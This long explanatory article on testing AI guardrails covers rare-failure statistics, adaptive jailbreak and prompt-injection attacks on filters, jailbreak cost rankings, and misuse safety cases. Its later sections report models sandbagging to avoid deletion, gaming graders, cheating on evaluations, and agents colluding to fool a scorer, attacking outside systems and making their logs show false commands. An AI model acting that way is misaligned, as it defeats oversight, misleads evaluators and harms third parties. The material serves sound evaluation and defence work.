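|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 minute | 20 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6.6 days | 200,000 hours |

The company's 1% limit is easy to test. A limit of one in 10,000 would take a chemist about a year to test, which a large AI company could afford. A limit of one in a million would take about a century of work, and the chemists would probably run out of genuinely different requests long before they finished.

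Whether the company needs such low rates depends on what it wants to promise. With 100 harmful requests a day, a 1% miss rate means 365 misses a year. To have a 90% chance of a whole year without a miss, the filter would need a miss rate of about one in 350,000, and the firm would need about a million test cases without a miss to demonstrate that rate. The 1993 argument therefore applies to a promise of "no misses this year" but not to a promise of "at most 1%".

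Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a similar limit on AI safety tests. Suppose a tester can run 100,000 prompts and wants to know whether a model's harm rate is *p* or half of *p*. If *p* is below about one in 72,000, a test that finds no harm will shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

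Skilled testers may offer a way round this. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team would beat a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If that team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is strong rather than weak rise ninefold. If the team would beat both kinds of system equally often, its failure is not evidence either way. But nobody knows these percentages for a real team until it has attacked systems whose strength is already known.

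Multiplying the failure rates of a filter and a model gives their combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. If the filter misses 1% of forbidden requests and the model fails to refuse 1%, the combined rate would then be one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A cleverly disguised request could easily be hard for both the filter and the model, so the firm has to measure directly how often both fail on the same request.

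### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A yes-or-no test loses information because it records a narrow pass the same way as an easy one. An engineer who wants to know how high a river might rise in a century looks at the highest level in each year and extrapolates, rather than just counting the years in which it overflowed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI models.

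The researchers estimate, for each request in a test set, the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones follow a pattern. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln *p* for the riskiest request tends to shrink by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Another fall of a quarter gives 5.2, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a chance of about one in 180. For 100,000 requests, it should be about one in 50. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values.

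The team mostly tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with real sampled answers, the team predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases.

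These forecasts require the probability of harm for each request, and measuring a small probability by repeating the request is slow. Angell and colleagues speed this up by altering the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Simply repeating the request would take 10 to 20 times as many samples.

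This improves on the rule of three, but an outside firm would need the model's weights to build the unsafe version, and an AI judge decides which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm some of their smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion. Both teams studied models without a separate guardrail. A firm could try the same kind of forecast on a filter's scores by looking at how close forbidden requests come to scoring below the threshold, but neither team tested that.

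Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation still applies. A statistical model that fits common failures may be wrong about very rare ones, and only the infeasible test could reveal the error. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but nobody has verified that. The forecasts are therefore more useful as warnings than as certificates. A high forecast gives the company a reason to fix the filter before anyone gets hurt. A low one is reassuring only if the pattern continues and users keep sending the same kinds of requests, but somebody trying to build a chemical weapon will change the request until it works.

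## What changes when attackers adapt to the guardrail?

A fixed test set measures how often a filter misses requests written in advance. A real attacker can see how the filter responds to one attempt and adjust the next. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

A combination lock shows why it matters whether attackers adapt. Take two locks with four-digit codes, one of which clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit. If a tester tries 300 random codes on each, each lock has about a 97% chance of staying shut, so the two will probably look equally good. But a thief who listens for the clicks needs at most 40 tries to open the faulty lock, ten for each dial, while the silent one takes about 5,000 on average. The test measures how rare the right code is, but the thief also learns from each wrong guess.

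A guardrail's responses also give attackers information. Even a fixed refusal shows that a particular wording failed, and some filters also return a score or their reasons, which the deployer may hide from users. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the filter misses request *x*. A fixed test estimates the average of *m*(*x*) over the requests in the test set. An attacker who searches well finds requests for which *m*(*x*) is close to its maximum over all possible requests, and that maximum can be 100% even when the average is 1%.

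### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But the team's paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers usually test against a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program with a small budget.

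The team used several kinds of automated search that learn from each failure, choosing the one most likely to work on each defence. It also ran a contest with over 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One of them, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test but 96% of the adapted ones.

Four of the 12 were filters. After every attempt, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In BELLS-O, PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with hardly any false alarms. The two studies used different cases, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a customer who had seen only the BELLS-O result would have badly overestimated PIGuard's protection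 against a persistent attacker.

On a selected set of defences and tasks, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if any one of hundreds of contestants succeeded, so this result is weak evidence of how well a typical contestant did.

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was. Their success rates are therefore not a forecast of how often real attackers succeed, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Keeping the design secret would have helped one defence only a little, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information.

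### The same test on agents

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison on AI agents. Both found that fixed tests make a defence look stronger than it is, though their headline numbers need careful interpretation.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on two small models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. This average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one model, and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

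The team's own defence trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. This is promising, but the same team built the defence and ran the attacks. Most of the 12 defences in the 2025 study also looked strong until someone else attacked them.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for web-browsing agents against malicious pop-ups. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over the ten or eleven defences tested on each of two types of agent. But fixed attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against agents with no defence, and most of the defences hardly lowered that rate. Adaptation made the most difference against the defence that had looked best, a detector called SnapGuard. On one type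 of agent, fixed attacks got past SnapGuard 15.9% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time after at most ten rounds of feedback.

Pop-ups tuned on one agent also worked, unchanged, on two others between 84% and 95% of the time. Such transfer weakens safeguards that limit the number of attempts, because attackers can develop an attack on another system first. The company in the chemical-weapons example closes an account after five flagged requests, but it bought its filter from a vendor, so an attacker could rent the same filter and practise on it in private.

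Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all of the original attacks, which had succeeded about 90% of the time. But it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The team did not try new attacks adapted to the retrained version. A vendor that says it has fixed a reported jailbreak should therefore have to show a new false-positive rate and let someone attack the filter again.

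### Why a password is easier to guard than "harm"

One study did find a defence that held. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a login token, into a chat model's hidden instructions. An AI attacker then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and building on the attempts that had got furthest.

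The team ran over 20,000 attacks on nine configurations: no defence, five defences that screen the input or instruct the model to protect itself, an output filter, everything combined, and everything except the output filter. After 25 rounds, the five had leaked only part of the hidden text. In longer campaigns all five gave up nearly everything, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. The two configurations with the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

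The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code, outside the model, that block any reply containing a piece of the hidden text. Its perfect score means less than it seems to, because the program that counted leaks checked for the same thing, so the filter blocked almost any reply that would have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if the model had disguised or reworded a secret, the reply would have passed the filter and not been counted.

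The configuration with everything except the output filter also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10 and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out word for word there either. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. Its best advice, to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, requires no product.

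There is still a good reason to prefer an exact check where possible. The company knows the password in advance, so a program can compare it with the reply character by character. Persuasive wording cannot change the result, and the comparison produces no score for an attacker to improve gradually.

No complete list of harmful answers exists. Rewording gets past an exact check for them, just as it gets past a list of banned phrases, so the company needs a classifier. An attacker can then search for cases where the classifier generalises badly.

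### The price of a jailbreak

Since a determined search so often succeeds, it is useful to know how much effort the search takes. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, tried to express this effort in dollars. In July 2026 it published a ranking of flagship models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the ranking in detail.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets usable answers to at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. FAR.AI split known jailbreak methods into 67 components and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. An experienced red-teamer then picked 500 more. FAR.AI tried a combination on all 72 requests only if it passed two smaller tests. In total, the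 testing used several hundred thousand prompts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |

The $58 is the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Many of these may be near copies, and an attacker would also have to pay to confirm that a jailbreak works reliably. Timm and colleagues account for both in a second calculation, which puts the price for Grok between $102 and $206 in the four areas where the random search succeeded. The announcement's lowest figure, $24 for help with cyberattacks, becomes $206. The ranking of the models stays the same.

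The $14,200, by contrast, comes from the rule of three. When a search finds no working jailbreaks, the calculation assumes there were about three to find, the most that is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. If FAR.AI had searched longer without success, the figure would therefore have been higher. The figure is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

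The results also depend on the AI grader that decided which answers were harmful. When people checked its work, they found it had missed 24% of the harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If it missed that many throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. This may partly explain Grok's and Gemini's clean results in biology. The results for Claude and GPT look more reliable, because people read 100 answers from an earlier model in each family and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

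The prices are also calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and doesn't adapt. The team left out methods that adjust to the model's replies because they were too expensive to run at this scale. The expert's results suggest how much leaving them out matters. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert relied on general experience and hadn't tuned the combinations to either model.

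FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the same applies to the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that it published alongside. To meet the standard, a model must resist the known jailbreaks in the collection and any that someone could readily discover by combining them. Because FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, a failure is strong evidence that a developer has neglected something its competitors do. A pass does not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve, but an outside firm could use the standard to reject a system before paying for a longer test.

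### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

Five days after the launch, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard. The article doesn't say who found the jailbreak or when, so it may not have been new.

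OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's safeguards in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

FAR.AI tested the model the following week, so the fixes may explain part of the difference, but access probably explains more. FAR.AI sent a fixed collection of attacks through the ordinary commercial service. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. A real attacker would have none of this information and would need more time than AISI's testers did. FAR.AI's result of zero probably overstates how well the model would resist an outsider who adapts.

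Computing power achieved less than skill and access did. OpenAI had used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's jailbreaks, by contrast, appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

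The previous model, GPT-5.5, shows the same contrast. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for this model either.

Neither measure covers narrow jailbreaks, which work on only a few kinds of request. Yet according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June, days after its launch.

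### Counting expert hours

AISI instead measures robustness by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Hours are easier to interpret than the dollar price of prompts because they include the time the expert spends thinking. Testers can also report hours for guardrails that nobody has broken. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for a new version of its classifiers in more than 1,700 hours. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three puts that rate below about one per 570 hours.

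These classifiers are not necessarily a hundred times stronger than GPT-5.5's safeguards, which lasted six hours. Total hours count a beginner's time the same as a specialist's, and a hundred people who each spend 17 hours may all give up at the same point. A new tool can also make earlier test results outdated. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

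### What a red-team report has to state

If a report says only "no jailbreak found", readers can't tell whether the red team tested for an afternoon or a year. The company's specification already sets each tester's time, training, methods and access, and the red team's report should state what these were in the actual test.

The budget should include hours per person, the number of attempts, and any computing power. Skill should cover experience with jailbreaks as well as chemistry, since FAR.AI's expert and a random search got very different results with the same components. The report should also describe the testers' access, including whether they saw scores or reasons, knew the policy's wording, or could practise on a copy of the filter. If the company closed their accounts after five flags, the report should say whether they got new ones.

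The stopping rule, which determines when the test ends, is the easiest to overlook. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the longest-lasting of the five defences that failed had leaked only a fragment by the end of the 25-round test, but later collapsed at round 277. A vendor could also repair the filter after each successful attack and end the test after the first clean round. That round would be evidence about the latest version, but a reader would judge it differently after learning that six earlier versions had failed. The firm should set the stopping rule before testing starts and report every round.

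For the chemical-weapons filter, a useful result might read, "59 testers with chemistry degrees and ordinary accounts each spent 40 hours, and none got a full answer to any of the ten questions." Another firm could repeat that test or object that real attackers would have more time, but it couldn't do either if it were told only that the filter "withstood expert red-teaming".

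## Does a working guardrail make the whole system safe?

Suppose the chemical-weapons filter passes every test in its specification, and none of the 59 testers gets a full answer in their 40 hours. The company can then truthfully say that the filter works as specified, but not yet that its assistant is safe against this misuse, because the filter covers only some of the ways the assistant could help somebody build a weapon.

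### Ways round a filter that works

An attacker can split a prohibited request into permitted questions about solvents, reaction temperatures and laboratory ventilation. Even a filter that reads whole conversations will miss the attack if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or asks another company's assistant half of them. The filter will have classified each question correctly, so a test that counts its errors will find none.

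The filter is also a separate program, so it protects only the copy of the model that sits behind it. If the company built its assistant on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can download the same model and run it without the filter. Someone who stole the weights of a secret model could do the same.

Inside the developer's own organisation, staff and test agents may also work without the filters that apply to customers. AISI discovered an incident of this kind in July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Filters on the public version of a model would not have prevented this.

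OpenAI had a larger incident the same month, when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then added safeguards to its internal use of its next flagship model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted model files, monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools, and alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it more widely.

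Finally, the policy may not cover the danger. If the assistant helps someone with a toxic compound missing from the specification's list, or with a bomb, the filter is following the policy when it lets the answer through.

### Why three layers can be little better than one

Developers usually respond to such gaps by adding layers. Suppose the assistant has an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, and each misses 1% of forbidden requests. Multiplying the three rates gives one miss in a million requests, which is right only if the layers fail independently.

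A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 99% of forbidden requests are plainly worded, and each layer misses 0.1% of those. The other 1% use a disguise that all three layers find hard, and each layer misses 90% of them. Each layer's overall miss rate is still about 1%. But all three layers miss 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the disguised requests, so an attacker who knows the disguise succeeds 73% of the time. Across all forbidden requests, about one in 137 gets through, which is over 7,000 times the one in a million that multiplying the three overall miss rates gives.

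Layers of protection are likely to have the same weakness if they come from the same source, such as two filters trained on the same public examples, or an output filter that is a smaller version of the model it checks. A layer adds more protection if it relies on different information. For example, an identity check on new customers, or a chemical supplier that refuses suspicious orders, doesn't depend on how somebody worded a prompt.

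### Building the argument for the whole system

A safety case is meant to connect test results like these to a claim about the whole system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded assistant adds no more expected harm than a threshold, *T*, which could be a number of deaths a year.

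The alternative, as AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out, is to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues assume that this developer has tested for the ability and found it, so the argument has to rely on the safeguards.

The evaluation starts with a red team. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Each tester tries to get the answers in any order, and may reword a request, split it up or assemble an answer from several conversations. Graders judge the information a tester ends up with, which partly addresses the problem of attackers splitting up requests. They score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model with no safeguards). Plotting each tester's answered requests against hours spent gives more information than recording only the time to a first jailbreak.

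Account bans complicate the measurement because a tester who keeps getting banned spends little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty in hours each time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods, which the testers can't try.

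### From hours to harm

If evading the safeguards plainly takes longer than the answers would save, experts may not need a calculation. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues offer an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to the harm people would cause without it. Its inputs are:

- *a*, the number of serious attempts a year, where a serious attempt lasts more than two weeks
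- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds

The annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The model takes the chance of success for each length of attempt, averages it over how long attackers persist, and multiplies the result by the number of attempts and the damage. The developer calculates *R* with no assistant, using *p*_none, and again with the safeguarded assistant, using *p*_post. The uplift is *R*_post − *R*_none.

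Nobody can observe *p*_post directly, so the model derives it from *p*_pre, the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* useful requests per month. Without safeguards, the attacker reaches request number *r* after *r*/*Q* months. With safeguards, evading them for those *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) months, which comes from the red team's curves. Then

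*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later. In this model, safeguards prevent harm solely because some attackers run out of patience.

### The chemical-weapons assistant in numbers

Every input in this example is invented. Experts expect 20 serious attempts a year, with ten deaths from each successful one. An attacker using an unprotected assistant has a zero chance of success after two weeks of work, 2% after one month, 8% after three, 10% after four and 26% after twelve, and the chance rises linearly between those points. For each month of work, the attacker needs answers to five forbidden requests.

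The specification's 40-hour test can't be used to estimate *E*(*r*), because when every tester fails, the result is a flat line at zero. So the firm pays the testers to continue, and they average 64 hours per answer. Five answers take 320 hours, or two months of full-time work. An attacker therefore needs three months to make each month of progress.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
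|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 6 | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 12 months | 2 | 8% | 26% | 10% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.22** | **1.24** | **0.32** |

The unprotected assistant would add 1.02 successes a year, or about ten deaths. The safeguarded one adds 0.10, or about one death, so it passes if the company has set *T* at two deaths a year.

This calculation doesn't use the filter's 1% miss rate. It depends on how long a determined person needs to get past the filter, and the average of 64 hours doesn't show whether that time is needed once or for every answer. Suppose the testers spent those hours finding one universal jailbreak, after which further answers took no extra work. An attacker would then need 64 hours once, instead of 64 hours per answer, and the expected deaths would rise from about one a year to more than seven. A report that gives only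 the time to the first answer would leave out this difference, because that time is the same in both cases.

The experts' guesses matter just as much. If they expected 50 attempts a year instead of 20, the estimate would rise to 2.5 added deaths and the assistant would fail, even with the same safeguards and test results.

### Updating the estimate after release

Once the assistant is public, many more people start looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working throughout deployment, searching social media and buying jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might. The developer uses each new result to update the estimate and must act before it crosses *T*, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

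In the worked example, suppose testers learn a trick that cuts the time needed to get an answer from 64 hours to 32. Each month of progress then takes two months instead of three, expected deaths rise to 2.7 a year, and the company has to respond.

The paper allows one month for this. Its simulation tests whether a month is quick enough by starting attempts at random times and then releasing a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, risk took three months to reach the threshold, because even attackers with full access needed time to finish. There would be no such margin for a harm that takes a few days or needs only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A chemical attack with easily bought ingredients might be one example.

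The company also can't retrain a filter it bought. Unless the vendor has promised fast repairs, the company's only certain way to respond within a month is to switch the assistant off.

### Which parts an outside firm can check

Clymer and colleagues set out their argument as a tree of claims and list the evidence for each. For several claims, the only evidence they list is "expert assessment". The table separates what a firm could verify from what would remain a judgement.

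| Assumption | What the firm can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by the tested route | Capability tests on other routes | Whether anyone has missed a route |
| The test requests represent what attackers need | Whether other experts choose similar ones | Which knowledge matters most |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | Settings, logs and attestations | Little |
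| Testers are at least as capable as novice attackers | Credentials, pay, resources, conflicts of interest | How capable real attackers are |
| The estimate for bans is cautious | How long testers take to get new accounts | What criminals could do that testers may not |
| The uplift figures are cautious | The arithmetic, and how much each input changes the result | Attempts, patience, chances of success, damage |
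| The developer will respond within a month | Drills and records of past repairs | Whether it will act when that is costly |
| The safeguards stay in place | Security around the weights | Whether a capable thief will try |

The last row needs more evidence than the paper provides. The paper offers only the developer's own commitments and one sentence claiming that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But a model dangerous enough to need this argument may also be valuable, which would give outsiders a motive to steal it.

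Clymer and colleagues call their uplift formula a toy model and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They respond by choosing cautious values, but add that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly. An outside firm can't determine how many people will attempt a chemical attack next year, but it can have several experts estimate ranges independently, run the model on the high and low values, and report whether the conclusion holds throughout. In the invented example the conclusion wouldn't hold, and the company ought to know that before it advertises a certificate.

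### When a system recognises the test

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a model with *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, may behave differently.

This hardly matters for a simple filter, because a traditional classifier has no goal that a good test result would serve. It may respond to wording typical of test sets, but realistic test cases solve that problem.

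Clymer and colleagues think the possibility that a model behaves well only in tests matters little for their misuse case too. To refuse in tests and then help real attackers, a model would need a goal that helping novices with weapons would advance, and it would have to hide this goal reliably. This argument seems reasonable for chatbots that answer questions. It is weaker when the claim is about an agent's own conduct, such as "this agent stays within its permissions", since the agent may have learned to respect limits mainly when somebody is checking.

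A guardrail that is a language model falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's downloadable classifier, for example, reasons about a policy before it gives a verdict. Such a guardrail could infer from 300 tidy, obviously harmful requests in a row that it is being tested, and be stricter than it would be with real traffic. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because training on graded examples could teach a model to take more care whenever a text looks like a graded example.

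### What happened when the stated consequences changed

The clearest evidence that such inferences can change a score comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, describes a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

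OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a test of this type in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The released version of o3 scored badly on purpose in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% late in training but before any safety training. The researchers also reversed the stated rule, so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. The model reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment. That comparison measured the model's reasoning, not its scores. The model may also have sometimes read the note as a hint that its user wanted a low score, which would be a misunderstanding, not a wish to survive.

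A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), changed the model's beliefs instead of the information in the test. It trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If one copy uses it 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A large gap means the model follows whichever style it believes graders reward.

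The gap grew over o3's training. The team then did the same with honesty, telling one copy that graders reward finishing the task at any cost and the other that they reward admitting failure. In one test, the model could finish only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it had been told about the grader. This shows that a model can score well on an honesty test just by predicting what the test rewards. It doesn't show that released models behave this way, because these were intermediate versions without safety training.

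### Models that cheat

Some models also try to pass tests in ways the tester didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It focused on hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. Every model tested went outside the limits in some runs, without being prompted to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on. The Decoder gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

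The rates are minimums, because AISI used an AI monitor that misses some cases. A firm also can't easily compare them with figures from other sources. AISI counts actions that are out of scope or against the rules, whereas NIST doesn't require a model to break an explicit rule. In one of NIST's examples, agents that were supposed to fix bugs found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. NIST also cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more, while AISI found no clear link with capability.

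Cheating on capability tests weakens the safety case because experts use those tests to help estimate *p*_pre. A model that cheats successfully looks more dangerous than it is, and one that fails on purpose looks safer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, based on the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, which is too wide a range to be of much use in a risk model.

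The attack on Hugging Face had a similar origin. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking benchmark. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They found a way to exchange messages and began looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

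The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so a false belief about the grading drove much of what the agents did.

Some agents also learned to make their records show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. All the cases it found were small in scale, but it warned that it might have missed subtler ones. An outside firm that relies on an agent's logs should therefore ask whether the agent could have altered them.

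### Countermeasures and how far they go

Clear instructions help a good deal. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, AISI put the model through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. But deployers' instructions will often be vague, so an outside firm should test the model with both kinds of instructions and report both results.

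Testers should also seal off the test environment and check that every task is solvable. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's exercises impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but secure infrastructure blocked the attempt.

Another approach is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept the real conversations and had GPT-6 Astra write the next turn using simulated tools. The model's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Another AI, asked to pick the real record from a pair, wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, which is only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

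A large sample doesn't solve the problem either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, which statistically puts the rate between about 0.1% and 0.3%. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

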